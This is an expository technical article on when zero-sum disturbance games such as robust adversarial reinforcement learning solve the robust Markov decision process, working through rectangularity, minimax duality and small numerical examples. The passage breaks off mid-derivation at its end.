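# When zero-sum disturbance games solve the robust Markov decision process

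## What is a disturbance game, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A disturbance game is a zero-sum game between an agent that controls a system, such as a robot, and an adversary that perturbs the agent's environment at each step to lower the agent's reward. Researchers use these games in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to prepare agents for conditions that differ from those in training. Robots, for example, often learn in a simulator that doesn't exactly match the real floor, motors and load. Researchers hope that a robot that has learned to walk while an adversary pushes it will also cope with a floor more slippery than the simulated one.

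The robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, formalises that aim as finding the policy with the best return under the worst dynamics in a stated set. Both the game and the robust MDP set a maximising agent against a minimising opponent, but a solution to one need not solve the other.

### The robust Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the system moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. The kernel, *P*, gives these probabilities. The agent collects a reward at every step, and its policy, π, gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. For a walking robot, the state consists of joint angles and velocities, the actions are motor commands, and the reward might grow with the distance covered.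 Friction and body mass are represented only through the kernel, because they affect where a given motor command takes the body.

The agent's score is the expected discounted return,

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation runs over all the courses that the walk could take under the policy π and the kernel *P*.

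An ordinary MDP has one kernel. In practice the engineer may know the dynamics only roughly, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set 𝒫 that holds every kernel consistent with what the engineer does know. The training set-up of a walking robot in *AURA* (2025) gives an idea of the ranges involved: the friction coefficient varies from 0.6 to 1.1, and a scaling factor on body mass goes up to 1.1. Each combination of friction and mass yields one kernel, and all the combinations together make up 𝒫. The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest return that it gets from any kernel in the set, and the robust MDP is the problem

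max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

Some authors call 𝒫 the ambiguity set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that researchers commonly assume this set is rectangular, meaning that it splits into independent parts for each state or each state-action pair.

A made-up example shows how taking the minimum affects the choice of policy. Suppose the robot has only two gaits. The fast one earns a reward of 2 on every step that the robot begins upright, the careful one earns 1.5, and a fall ends all reward. Neither gait causes a fall on the grippiest floor. On the most slippery floor, the fast gait causes a fall on one step in five and the careful gait on one in twenty. With γ = 0.9, the fast gait has an expected return of 20 on the grippiest floor and about 7.1 on the most slippery, while the careful gait has 15 and about 10.3. If both floors are equally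 likely, the fast gait has the better average (13.6 against 12.7). But the careful gait is optimal in the robust MDP because its worst-case return is higher (10.3 against 7.1), and this would be true however rare the slippery floor was.

The robust MDP has a different goal from training in *AURA*, where the simulator draws friction at random from an interval and the robot learns to do well on average. Optimizing for the worst case requires only the set of possible kernels, whereas averaging also requires a probability for each one. This makes the worst case attractive when nobody knows the probabilities, but the solution then depends heavily on where the set's boundaries lie.

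### Model errors as an opponent's moves

The idea of replacing an uncertain kernel with an opponent who pushes the system comes from control theory, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005) brought it into reinforcement learning. When a model is wrong, the real system drifts away from the state the model predicted. An engineer can describe this drift as if the model were right and an outside input, *w*, had pushed the system off course. Random noise is a poor substitute for *w* because disturbances caused by modelling error can be strongly correlated, as Morimoto and Doya point out in the conference version of the paper. For example, a pendulum heavier than its model deviates in the same way each time it passes the same point. Morimoto and Doya therefore look for a controller that copes with the worst disturbance, whatever its pattern.

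H-infinity control, the theory they draw on, states this as a limit on gain, the largest ratio, in root-mean-square terms, of a system's output to the disturbance that drives it. If *z* is the error that the controller should keep small, a gain of at most *c* means that

∫ |z|² dt ≤ c² ∫ |w|² dt

for every disturbance *w*, with the system starting at rest. A controller that keeps the left side minus the right side as small as possible, against a disturbance that makes the same difference as large as possible, is playing a zero-sum game.

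Morimoto and Doya adapt the game to rewards. They add a term to the agent's ordinary reward *r*, so that the total at each moment is r + c²|w|². The agent, called the actor, chooses its control input to maximise the discounted sum of this total, while a second learner, the disturber, chooses *w* to minimise it. Because a push of size |w| adds c²|w|² to the total, the disturber gains from pushing only when the push reduces the agent's ordinary reward by more than that. A third component, the critic, estimates the value of each state. The actor and disturber learn at the same time by trying small random variations on their current behaviour and using the critic's prediction errors to adjust it, the actor towards higher value and the disturber towards lower value.

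A change in a physical parameter can act like a force. For example, the survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which shares its title with Morimoto and Doya's paper, explains that more friction acts like a force at the point of contact against the direction of motion, and less friction like a force along it. The idea of an opponent who controls the dynamics is older than this line of work. Lloyd Shapley introduced zero-sum games played over a changing state in 1953, and according to Grand-Clément, the first paper on robust MDPs, by Satia and Lave in 1973, noted the resemblance between robust MDPs and these games.

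### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

The best-known modern version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), from the 2017 paper of the same name by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues. They wanted, for example, a simulated walker that learned on carpet to be able to walk on ice. They thought it infeasible to list every parameter that might change between the two surfaces or to sample every possible disturbance, so they used a second neural network to find damaging disturbances.

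In RARL the adversary applies forces at points the designers choose in advance. For the two-legged Walker2D it pushes both feet, each with a horizontal and a vertical component, so its action consists of four numbers. For the one-legged Hopper it pushes the foot, and for a pole balanced on a cart it pushes the centre of the pole. The agent and the adversary both see the current state and act simultaneously. If the agent receives reward *r*, the adversary receives −*r*. RARL sets the disturbance strength by limiting the magnitude of the force, whereas Morimoto and Doya's game penalises the adversary for using force.

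Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Both policies, μ for the agent and ν for the adversary, start from random parameters.
2. With ν frozen, the two play a batch of runs in the simulator. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm takes the states, the agent's actions and the agent's rewards from these runs and improves μ. This happens a set number of times, with a fresh batch for each update.
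3. With μ frozen, the two play new batches, and the same algorithm improves ν from the states, the adversary's actions and the rewards −r.
4. The procedure goes back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Pinto and colleagues ran 100 such rounds for the pole and 500 for the other robots, using trust region policy optimisation, which keeps each policy update small. Exact methods for games of this kind solve a min-max problem at every iteration, which is usually intractable with continuous forces and torques. Training the agent and adversary in turn replaces this with two ordinary learning problems. The adversary has to keep learning because an agent trained against a frozen one could memorise its behaviour. The adversary learns to push differently in different states. In the illustrations in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, it pushes a tilted pole further over, but when the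 pole is upright and the cart is moving fast, it pushes in the direction of the cart's motion, which forces the cart to speed up or drop the pole.

Step 2 contains the link to the robust MDP. While ν stays frozen, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, whose kernel combines the simulator's physics with the adversary's pushes:

P_ν(s′ | s, a) = E[ P(s′ | s, a, b) ], with the push b drawn from ν(s).

Each adversary policy defines one such kernel, and the kernels from all policies within the force limit form the game's uncertainty set. This set is implicit and is determined entirely by where the adversary may push and how hard.

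Pinto and colleagues motivate the game slightly differently. They start from the average return over the worst few per cent of possible environments and argue that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller percentage. This is an intuition, since a limit on the adversary's force does not convert into a percentile of environments. The approach is still used, though. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) trains a two-legged robot with an adversary.

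### Equilibrium, commitment and mixing

A game with a single move is enough to define the game theory terms needed to describe a solution of a disturbance game. A robot will be pushed once, from the left or the right, and must choose which side to brace before it sees the push. Its return is 1 if it braces on the correct side and 0 otherwise.

| | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
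| **Brace left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Brace right** | 0 | 1 |

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed strategy of the other player. The agent's best response to a push from the left is to brace left, and the adversary's best response to an agent that braces left is to push from the right. An equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. None of the four cells is an equilibrium, because in each one either the agent or the adversary would rather switch.

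The leader-follower (Stackelberg) solution is the agent's best policy when the adversary sees that policy and then responds optimally. An agent that commits to either side here gets 0, which is the maximum of the minimum. If the adversary had to commit first, the agent would get 1, which is the minimum of the maximum.

Mixed strategies close this gap. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over policies, from which the player draws one before play. If the agent braces left with probability *x*, a push from the left gives an expected return of *x* and a push from the right gives 1 − *x*. An adversary that knows *x* picks the push with the smaller return, so the agent does best with *x* = ½, which guarantees an expected return of ½. If the adversary also pushes from each side with probability ½, the two mixtures form an equilibrium with the same expected return, and it no longer matters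 who commits first.

This depends on what the follower sees. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a mixture differs from drawing a pure strategy at random and then committing to it. In the second case the follower sees the result of the draw, and the robot is back at 0. Tasks with many steps need a further distinction. A policy that picks a new random action at each step is still one policy, whereas a mixed strategy draws a whole policy once and keeps it for the entire walk. The two are equivalent when there is only one move.

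In these terms, the robust MDP is a leader-follower problem in which the policy is chosen first, followed by the worst kernel for that policy. RARL is instead meant to find an equilibrium. Pinto and colleagues write the value of their game as both a max-min and a min-max and treat the two as equal. In the bracing game, they are equal only if mixed strategies are allowed.

### Three questions in one

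A walker trained with RARL may fall on ice for any of three unrelated reasons. Asking whether the game solves the robust MDP does not distinguish between them, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Whether the two problems have the same solution has to be settled by proof, and the question would arise even with perfect training. Grand-Clément points out that in the robust MDP, the policy may react to everything that has happened so far, while the opponent must pick one kernel before the start and keep it. In a walking task, for example, a carpeted floor stays carpeted for the whole walk. The adversary in a disturbance game sees the state before it moves at each step, so it can make the ground slippery whenever the left foot lands and grippy whenever the right one does, which no single floor would do. A policy that guards against this may be needlessly cautious on every real floor.

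The disturbances available to the adversary may not match the real uncertainty. Pinto and colleagues hypothesize that a policy robust to all disturbances will be robust to changes between training and test. But their walker's adversary only pushes the feet, with limited force, while a heavier torso changes how the torso moves. The game's uncertainty set may leave out kernels that the robot will meet and include others that no floor or payload could produce. If the set is wrong, even an exact equilibrium solves a different problem from the one the robot faces. Because the adversary acts in a simulator, designers could also let it change the friction or the mass itself.

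RARL training may not find the game's solution. It ends after a preset number of rounds, and the resulting networks need not be best responses to each other. The 2022 survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method came without theoretical guarantees. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can converge faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. A high reward at the end of training doesn't show that training found the solution, because it measures the agent only against the adversary that training produced, and training may have missed a worse disturbance within the same force limit.

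## When does the game's equilibrium give the robust optimum?

A disturbance game and a robust MDP have the same solution for a large class of uncertainty sets. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, the score is the discounted return, and the adversary can choose the dynamics in each state independently of its choices in other states. If the uncertainty set is also compact and convex, the game has an equilibrium, and the equilibrium policy has the highest worst-case return. A compact set is bounded and includes its boundary, so a worst choice of dynamics exists. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.

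### Rectangular uncertainty sets

A kernel is a table with one row for each state-action pair, and the row for (s, a) lists the probabilities of the next states. Let P_s be the rows for state s, one per action. An uncertainty set 𝒫 is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose P_s for each state from a set 𝒫_s, independently of its choices for the other states. It is sa-rectangular if the adversary can choose each row from its own set 𝒫_sa, independently of the other rows. Similarly, in a rectangle in the plane, the range of one coordinate does not depend on the value of the other. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

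Engineers can build such sets from data by estimating each row from observed transitions and then admitting every row within some distance of the estimate. A separate limit for each row gives an sa-rectangular set. A single limit per state, on the combined distance of all its rows, gives an s-rectangular set, in which a larger error in one row reduces the error allowed in the state's other rows.

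Grand-Clément suggests checking an example for s-rectangularity by looking for an unknown parameter that affects the transitions out of two different states. If there is one, the set is not s-rectangular. A floor with one unknown friction coefficient fails this test, because the same coefficient affects every step the robot takes.

The uncertainty set in RARL is s-rectangular, because the adversary's policy picks a distribution over pushes in each state independently of its choices in other states. The set is also convex, because the adversary can mix any two distributions of pushes. It is generally not sa-rectangular, because the agent and adversary move at the same time, so the adversary can't choose a different distribution for each action the agent might take.

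### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity lets the agent work out its policy one state at a time. Let v(s) be the highest return that it can guarantee from state *s*. For a compact, convex s-rectangular set, these numbers satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over π(·|s) of min over P_s in 𝒫_s of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ].

The term in square brackets is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent chooses its action probabilities in *s* to maximize the expected total, and the adversary then chooses the rows of *s* to minimize it.

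The equation is simpler for an sa-rectangular set. The adversary can find the worst row for each action separately, so a policy that mixes actions gets the average of their separate worst cases. An average never exceeds its largest term, which means that the agent loses nothing by picking a single action:

v(s) = max over a of min over P(·|s, a) in 𝒫_sa of Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ].

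One can solve either equation by starting from any guess for *v*, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the equation's only solution.

This procedure converges for any compact set, rectangular or not, but its result may not be the robust optimum. The right-hand side minimises separately in each state, so the adversary can choose separately in each state even when the uncertainty set doesn't allow it. Grand-Clément proves that for every compact, convex set that is not s-rectangular, there are rewards, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states for which the equation gives the wrong answer.

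### Two games for two kinds of set

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes exact reductions, where a theorem guarantees that translating one model into another preserves values and solutions, from structural analogies, where the models only look alike. By this standard, the robust MDP is in general only analogous to a game. The reduction is exact when the uncertainty sets are rectangular and rewards are discounted, but the type of game depends on the type of set.

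An sa-rectangular set gives a turn-based game with one position for each state *s* and one for each pair (s, a). At *s* the agent picks an action *a*, which takes the game to (s, a) without reward. There the adversary, which knows *a*, picks a row from 𝒫_sa. The next state follows at random from that row, and the agent collects its reward. One step of the robust MDP takes two turns, so the discount factor per turn is √γ, and the rewards need rescaling to match.

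A compact, convex s-rectangular set gives a simultaneous-move game. In state *s* the agent picks an action while the adversary, without knowing that action, picks P_s, a table with a row for every action. Both players may randomise, so the adversary could draw a different P_s at each visit. This gives the adversary no advantage, because drawing one of two tables with equal probability at each visit gives the same transition probabilities as using their average, which a convex set already contains.

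In the bracing game, the robot can guarantee an expected return of ½ if both players move at once, but nothing if the adversary sees the brace first. Replacing an s-rectangular set with a larger sa-rectangular one makes the computation easier, but may eliminate everything the agent could have gained by being unpredictable.

RARL is a simultaneous game. In a version with finitely many states and actions, an exact equilibrium would therefore be a robust optimum, but only for the set of kernels the adversary's pushes can produce.

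Satia and Lave compared their robust MDP to Shapley's stochastic games, in which both players move at once. Grand-Clément points out, however, that their uncertainty sets were of the kind now called sa-rectangular, which is closer to the turn-based game. In 2005, Iyengar and, in a separate paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave the sa-rectangular model its modern form. They described the link to turn-based games and supplied algorithms for sets based on common measures of distance. In a 2007 thesis, Le Tallec used Shapley's results to prove that s-rectangular robust MDPs have an equilibrium. Wiesemann and colleagues introduced the name "s-rectangular" in 2013 and showed that a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal for such sets, though it may have to randomise.

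The models still differ in that each player in a stochastic game may react to the other's earlier moves, while in a robust MDP the adversary keeps to one kernel and the agent sees only states and actions. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, call this distinction fundamental and note that the robust MDP literature has paid it little attention. They also prove that it does not affect the best worst-case return when rewards are discounted and the uncertainty set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, because both players then have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

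The adversary that makes the ground slippery under only one foot also needs no memory, because the state indicates which foot is landing. Its strategy is therefore a single fixed kernel, which a rectangular set contains if both surfaces are possible in every state.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Moving second is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game, because the second player knows what the first has chosen. For any uncertainty set, therefore,

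max over π of min over P of R(π, P) ≤ min over P of max over π of R(π, P).

Strong duality means that the two sides are equal. Grand-Clément proves it for every compact, convex s-rectangular set, with π ranging over policies that depend only on the current state.

The standard tool for such results is Sion's minimax theorem, which lets the maximum and minimum swap order without changing the value. It applies when both players choose from compact, convex sets and the payoff is continuous, quasi-concave in the maximiser's choice and quasi-convex in the minimiser's. Quasi-concave means that blending two of the maximiser's choices never gives a payoff below the lower of their two payoffs. Quasi-convex means that blending two of the minimiser's choices never gives a payoff above the higher of theirs.

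The return R(π, P) can violate these conditions. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or walk on to a junction, where one turn leads to a reward worth 1 after discounting and the other leads to no reward. A policy that takes the immediate reward gets 1, even if it would have made the wrong turn at the junction. A policy that walks on and makes the correct turn also gets 1. A policy that blends these two with even odds at both points takes the immediate reward half the time. When it walks on, it makes the wrong turn half the time, so its return is only ¾.

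The proof gets round this by applying Sion's theorem inside the Bellman equation, in one state at a time. For fixed numbers *v*, let

L_s(π, P, v) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ].

This expression is linear in the action probabilities when the kernel is fixed, and linear in the kernel when the action probabilities are fixed, so it meets Sion's conditions. The remaining work is to get from the return to L_s and back:

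1. For a fixed policy and kernel, the true values of the states are the smallest numbers *v* that satisfy v(s) ≥ L_s(π, P, v) in every state. The return is therefore the smallest possible average of *v* over the starting states, subject to these constraints.
2. Minimising over the kernel as well changes each constraint to v(s) ≥ min over P of L_s(π, P, v). This step depends on s-rectangularity, because the rows that are worst in the different states must fit together into one kernel that belongs to 𝒫.
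3. Maximising over the policy changes each constraint to v(s) ≥ max over π of min over P of L_s(π, P, v). Here the proof uses the fact that a policy can combine any choices in different states, so the set of policies is itself rectangular.
4. Sion's theorem lets the maximum and minimum change places in each constraint.
5. The same moves in reverse, taking out first the minimum over P and then the maximum over π, lead to min over P of max over π of R(π, P).

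The resulting policy is optimal from every starting state, whether or not the agent's rival has memory. It may have to randomise, but if the rows in 𝒫_s can vary in only *d* independent directions, the agent never needs to mix more than *d* + 1 actions in state *s*.

Grand-Clément adds a new proof in the style of Nash's argument for finite games. The aim is to find a policy and a kernel that are best responses to each other. The junction example would be a problem here too, because it has two optimal policies whose blend is not optimal. The proof therefore uses only best responses that are optimal from every state, which excludes the policy that would make the wrong turn.

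Strong duality is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium. Suppose that π* and P* are best responses to each other. Then

max over π of min over P of R(π, P) ≥ min over P of R(π*, P) = R(π*, P*) = max over π of R(π, P*) ≥ min over P of max over π of R(π, P).

The left end can never be larger than the right end, so all these quantities are equal. In particular, the worst-case return of π* equals the best that any policy can achieve, so π* is a robust optimum. Conversely, if strong duality holds, a policy that solves the max-min problem and a kernel that solves the min-max problem form an equilibrium.

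The chain of inequalities uses neither rectangularity nor convexity, so if a policy and a fixed kernel in any uncertainty set are best responses to each other, the policy is a robust optimum. Rectangularity and convexity matter because they guarantee that such a pair exists.

An s-rectangular set that is not convex may have no such pair. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The uncertainty set contains only two kernels, which differ in which action leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9, a policy without memory can guarantee a return of only about 2.37, by choosing at random every time. An agent with memory can choose at random once, see where it lands and pick the good action from then on, which guarantees about 4.29.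 In the simultaneous-move game, the adversary can switch kernels at every visit, so what the agent has learned is useless and the value is about 2.37. The game therefore has a solution, but its value is lower than the return an agent with memory can guarantee in the robust MDP.

If the uncertainty set is compact and sa-rectangular, the equilibrium gives the robust optimum even when the set is not convex. For fixed *v*, the adversary can combine the worst row for each state-action pair into one kernel. This kernel is the worst reply to every action at once, so the adversary gains nothing from knowing which action the agent will take. The order of play therefore makes no difference, and neither player needs to randomise. However, the kernel depends on *v*, so this construction does not produce one kernel that is worst for all policies.

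### A best response to the worst kernel can fail

In an equilibrium, the robust policy is a best response to the worst kernel. But a policy that is optimal for the worst kernel is not always robust. A small example from Grand-Clément's notes shows why.

The agent is in a state where it can take action 1 or action 2. Action 1 ends the task with probability *p* and gives a reward of 1 if it does. Action 2 ends the task with probability 1 − *p* and gives a reward of 2 if it does. Otherwise the agent stays in the same state and chooses again, with a discount factor of ½. The only unknown is *p*, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Since *p* affects both actions in one state, the uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular.

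If *v* is the value of the state, the Bellman equation describes a game with four possible outcomes:

| | p = 1 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1 | v/2 |
| **Action 2** | v/2 | 2 |

The entries v/2 stand for the cases where the agent stays and tries again. Solving this small game repeatedly, starting from v = 0, gives 0.667, 0.810, 0.838 and 0.844, which approach the exact value 2 − 2/√3 ≈ 0.845.

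Let *x* be the probability that the agent takes action 1. Its return is then

2[xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p)] / [1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)].

For any fixed *x*, this is lowest at p = 0 or p = 1, where it equals 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) or 2x/(1 + x). The agent does best by making the two equal, which requires x² + 2x − 2 = 0 and gives x = √3 − 1, or about 0.732. The adversary does best by making the agent indifferent between its two actions, which gives the same equation for *p*, so p = √3 − 1.

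The formula gives these returns for three policies:

| Policy | p = 0 | p = 0.732 | p = 1 | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0 | 0.845 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 2 | 0.845 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.732 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 |

A policy can be optimal against the worst kernel without being robust. Against the worst kernel here, p = 0.732, all three policies are optimal. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, and a standard planning algorithm would normally return one. In this case it would return either "always action 1" or "always action 2", and neither guarantees anything.

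This is also a problem for training. If the adversary has already found p = 0.732 and stays there, every policy earns the agent the same expected return, so the reward gives it no incentive to move towards x = 0.732 or stay there.

Conversely, a robust policy and a worst case for it need not form an equilibrium. The robust policy's return is 0.845 for every value of *p*, so every value is a worst case for it. But *p* = 0 does not form an equilibrium with this policy, because an agent facing *p* = 0 would switch to action 2 and get a return of 2.

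With an sa-rectangular set, planning against the worst kernel is safe if the adversary builds that kernel by choosing the worst row for each state-action pair, using the solution *v* of the Bellman equation. Each action then has its worst possible consequences, so any policy that is optimal from every state against this kernel is robust. But letting the adversary choose each row separately can lower the best guaranteed return. If the adversary in the example could choose a separate *p* for each action, it would set p = 0 for action 1 and p = 1 for action 2. The task would never end, and the best guaranteed return would drop from 0.845 to 0.

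### Long-run average reward

All of these results rely on discounting. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that in some applications the discount factor has no natural meaning and is there mainly to make algorithms converge. The designer of a walking robot, for instance, may care about its average speed over a long walk.

For compact sa-rectangular sets, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is still optimal for the average reward, although there may be no kernel that attains its worst case. For s-rectangular sets, an optimal policy may not exist, and if one does, it may have to change its behaviour over time.

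Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, cite an example based on the Big Match, a classical game, in which an agent with memory can guarantee more reward than any agent without it. A simplified version shows how this happens. Before the game starts, the adversary chooses a probability *p* between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent either waits or stops. If it waits, it gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 otherwise, and play continues to the next round. If it stops, its reward is drawn once, as 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and it gets that same reward in every later round.

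An agent without memory stops with the same probability in every round. If this probability is above zero, the agent eventually stops and its average reward is *p*, which the adversary can set to 0. If the probability is zero, the agent waits forever and its average reward is 1 − *p*, which the adversary can also set to 0. So no policy without memory guarantees an average above 0. An agent with memory can wait for one round, then stop if it got 0 and wait forever if it got 1. Its expected average is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is at least ½ for every *p*.

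Discounting hides the problem. If the score is the discounted average (the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ), an agent without memory can guarantee ½ by stopping with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) in each round, which is about 1% for γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, this probability shrinks to zero, and the policy approaches one that waits forever and guarantees nothing. Robust policies for discount factors approaching 1 can therefore converge to a policy that is not robust.

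Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that, for average rewards, every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a value, meaning that the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter. But the strategies that come close to this value may need the whole history of play, including the opponent's past moves. The adversary in a robust MDP cannot use such a strategy because it has to commit to one kernel. Grand-Clément notes that the theorem therefore does not carry over directly.

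Wang and Si look for conditions under which a version of the Bellman equation still works:

u(s) + α = max over π(·|s) of min over P_s in 𝒫_s of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a) + u(s′) ].

Here α is the average reward, which is the same from every starting state, and u(s) measures how favourable it is to start in *s*. If the equation has a solution, α is the highest average reward the agent can guarantee against an adversary with memory, and the agent needs no memory to do so. If the adversary must use the same kernel throughout, an agent with memory may be able to guarantee more than α.

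For compact, convex choice sets, Wang and Si prove that a solution exists if either player can always steer the system from any state to any other, apart from states that the system eventually leaves for good. Here "always" means for every memoryless policy of the agent if the adversary is steering, and under every kernel in the uncertainty set if the agent is. The waiting game doesn't meet this condition for either player, because neither can change the reward once the agent has stopped.

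## What if the uncertainty is shared across states or fixed over time?

When a robot walks on a floor with one unknown friction coefficient, the uncertainty set is not rectangular because the same coefficient applies in every state. An adversary that picks the friction anew at each step can use different values in different states. The game still has a solution, but it solves a robust MDP with a larger uncertainty set, and the resulting policy can be wrong for the robot's actual floor.

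### A route that the game gets wrong

Suppose a robot has to get to the other side of a hill. It can take a safe route around the hill, worth 0.6, or a risky route over the top. On the risky route, the robot first climbs, which succeeds with probability *p*, then slides down the far side, which succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Friction helps the climb and hinders the slide, so *p* rises with friction. Each success earns a reward of 1, and the robot attempts the slide even if the climb fails. The designer knows only that *p* lies between 0 and 1. The example ignores discounting.

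If the friction is fixed, the risky route has an expected return of *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1, whatever *p* is. Its worst-case return is therefore 1, and the solution of the robust MDP is to go over the top.

An adversary that chooses *p* at each step sets *p* = 0 for the climb and *p* = 1 for the slide. Both stages fail, so the risky route is worth 0 and the safe route is the exact solution of the game. The robot therefore gives up 0.4 that it could have had for certain, and better training would not change this.

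The risky route does well on a real hill because no surface is bad for both the climb and the slide. The adversary defeats it by combining the climb from one surface with the slide from another.

### What the adversary knows when it chooses

Grand-Clément distinguishes three adversaries that can change the kernel at every step. All of them remember the earlier states and actions, but they differ in what they know about the current step:

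- The after-action adversary sees the current state and the agent's action, then picks the row for that pair from any kernel in 𝒫.
- The after-state adversary sees the current state but not the action, and picks the rows for that state from any kernel in 𝒫.
- The before-state adversary picks a whole kernel from 𝒫 before it sees the current state.

The adversary in RARL is of the after-state kind.

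A small example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how much the timing matters. The uncertainty set contains two kernels, "setting 1" and "setting 2". In state A, the agent wins a reward of 1 if it picks the action whose number matches the setting, and otherwise the task ends with nothing. In state B, the agent's action has no effect: setting 1 ends the task with nothing, and setting 2 takes the agent to A. The agent starts in A or B with equal probability, and the discount factor is ½. The best return that the agent can guarantee depends on when the adversary chooses the setting:

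| When the adversary chooses | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Once, before the start | 0.375 |
| At each step, before seeing the state | 0.3125 |
| At each step, after seeing the state | 0.25 |
| At each step, after seeing the state and the action | 0 |

With a fixed setting, an agent that arrives in A from B knows the setting must be 2, so it picks action 2 and wins. The before-state adversary can switch settings once the agent has reached A, so the agent has to guess. But this adversary has to choose its first setting without knowing whether the agent starts in A or B. The after-state adversary does know, so it ends the task at once whenever the agent starts in B. The after-action adversary also sees which action the agent picks in A and chooses the setting that makes that action wrong.

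### The rectangular hull

The games against the after-state and after-action adversaries amount to robust MDPs over a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains 𝒫. The s-rectangular hull is

hull_s(𝒫) = { P : for every state s there is a kernel Q in 𝒫 with P_s = Q_s },

where Q may differ from state to state. The sa-rectangular hull is built in the same way from single rows. Suppose friction has two possible values and affects every row in a task with ten states and three actions. Then 𝒫 contains 2 kernels, its s-rectangular hull contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and its sa-rectangular hull contains 2³⁰, or about a billion.

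Grand-Clément proves two theorems for compact uncertainty sets. Against the after-action adversary, a memoryless policy's return equals its worst-case return over the sa-rectangular hull, and some memoryless policy solves both the game and the robust MDP over that hull. The same holds for the after-state adversary and the s-rectangular hull if that hull is convex, which it always is when 𝒫 is convex. If the hull is not convex, solving the game still gives the best memoryless policy for the hull, but a policy with memory may do better against a fixed kernel.

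Once the agent fixes a memoryless policy, the after-state adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action in state *s* is the choice of P_s. Every such MDP has an optimal policy that makes the same choice at each visit to a state, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice between visits. Its choices, one for each state, therefore make up a single fixed kernel. But these choices need not share one friction coefficient (on the hill, the adversary chooses low friction for the climb and high friction for the slide), so the kernel lies in the hull but may lie outside 𝒫.

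Because the hull contains 𝒫, the agent can still guarantee a return equal to the game's value in the original problem, though this may be lower than the best available guarantee.

Neither hull describes the game against the before-state adversary, which has to act on probabilities for the current state. Its task is a partially observable MDP, in which the player doesn't fully see the state. The agent's best policy may also have to change over time. In the example with two settings, an agent in A should pick action 1 with probability 5/8 at the first step and 1/2 at the second.

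This adversary applies one kernel to all states at any given moment, but it can still greatly reduce the return by changing the kernel over time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the system has two states and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One kernel sends both states to the first state, another sends both to the second, and 𝒫 contains these two kernels and all their weighted averages. With γ = 0.9, the return under any fixed kernel is at least 4.99. An adversary that alternates between the two kernels makes the system change state at every step, which reduces the return to 0.

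### When the hull makes no difference

Sharing a coefficient across states matters only if the adversary would choose different values in different states. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps, where each step has its own set of kernels. They compare a game in which the adversary chooses a kernel after seeing the state with a "static" problem in which it commits to its kernels in advance. The two problems have the same solution if, at each step, one kernel is worst for every state and action, given the values of the possible next states.

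A designer can use the same idea to check the result of a game. Suppose that, in the equilibrium over the hull, the adversary's choices in all the states match the same friction coefficient. Then the adversary's kernel belongs to 𝒫, so it and the agent's policy are also best responses to each other in the original problem, and the policy is a robust optimum there.

This is plausible for many walking tasks, where the most slippery floor is the worst one at every step. It fails when the same change helps in some states and hurts in others. For instance, extra mass may steady a robot against a push but make it harder to stop.

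### What the agent can learn during play

A fixed kernel also gives the agent something to learn. In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, memory raised the guaranteed return from about 2.37 to 4.29 for γ = 0.9. To see where the gain comes from, let *p* be 1 if action 1 leads to the good state and 0 if action 2 does. Each round takes two steps, so an agent that picks action 1 with probability *x* in every round has the return

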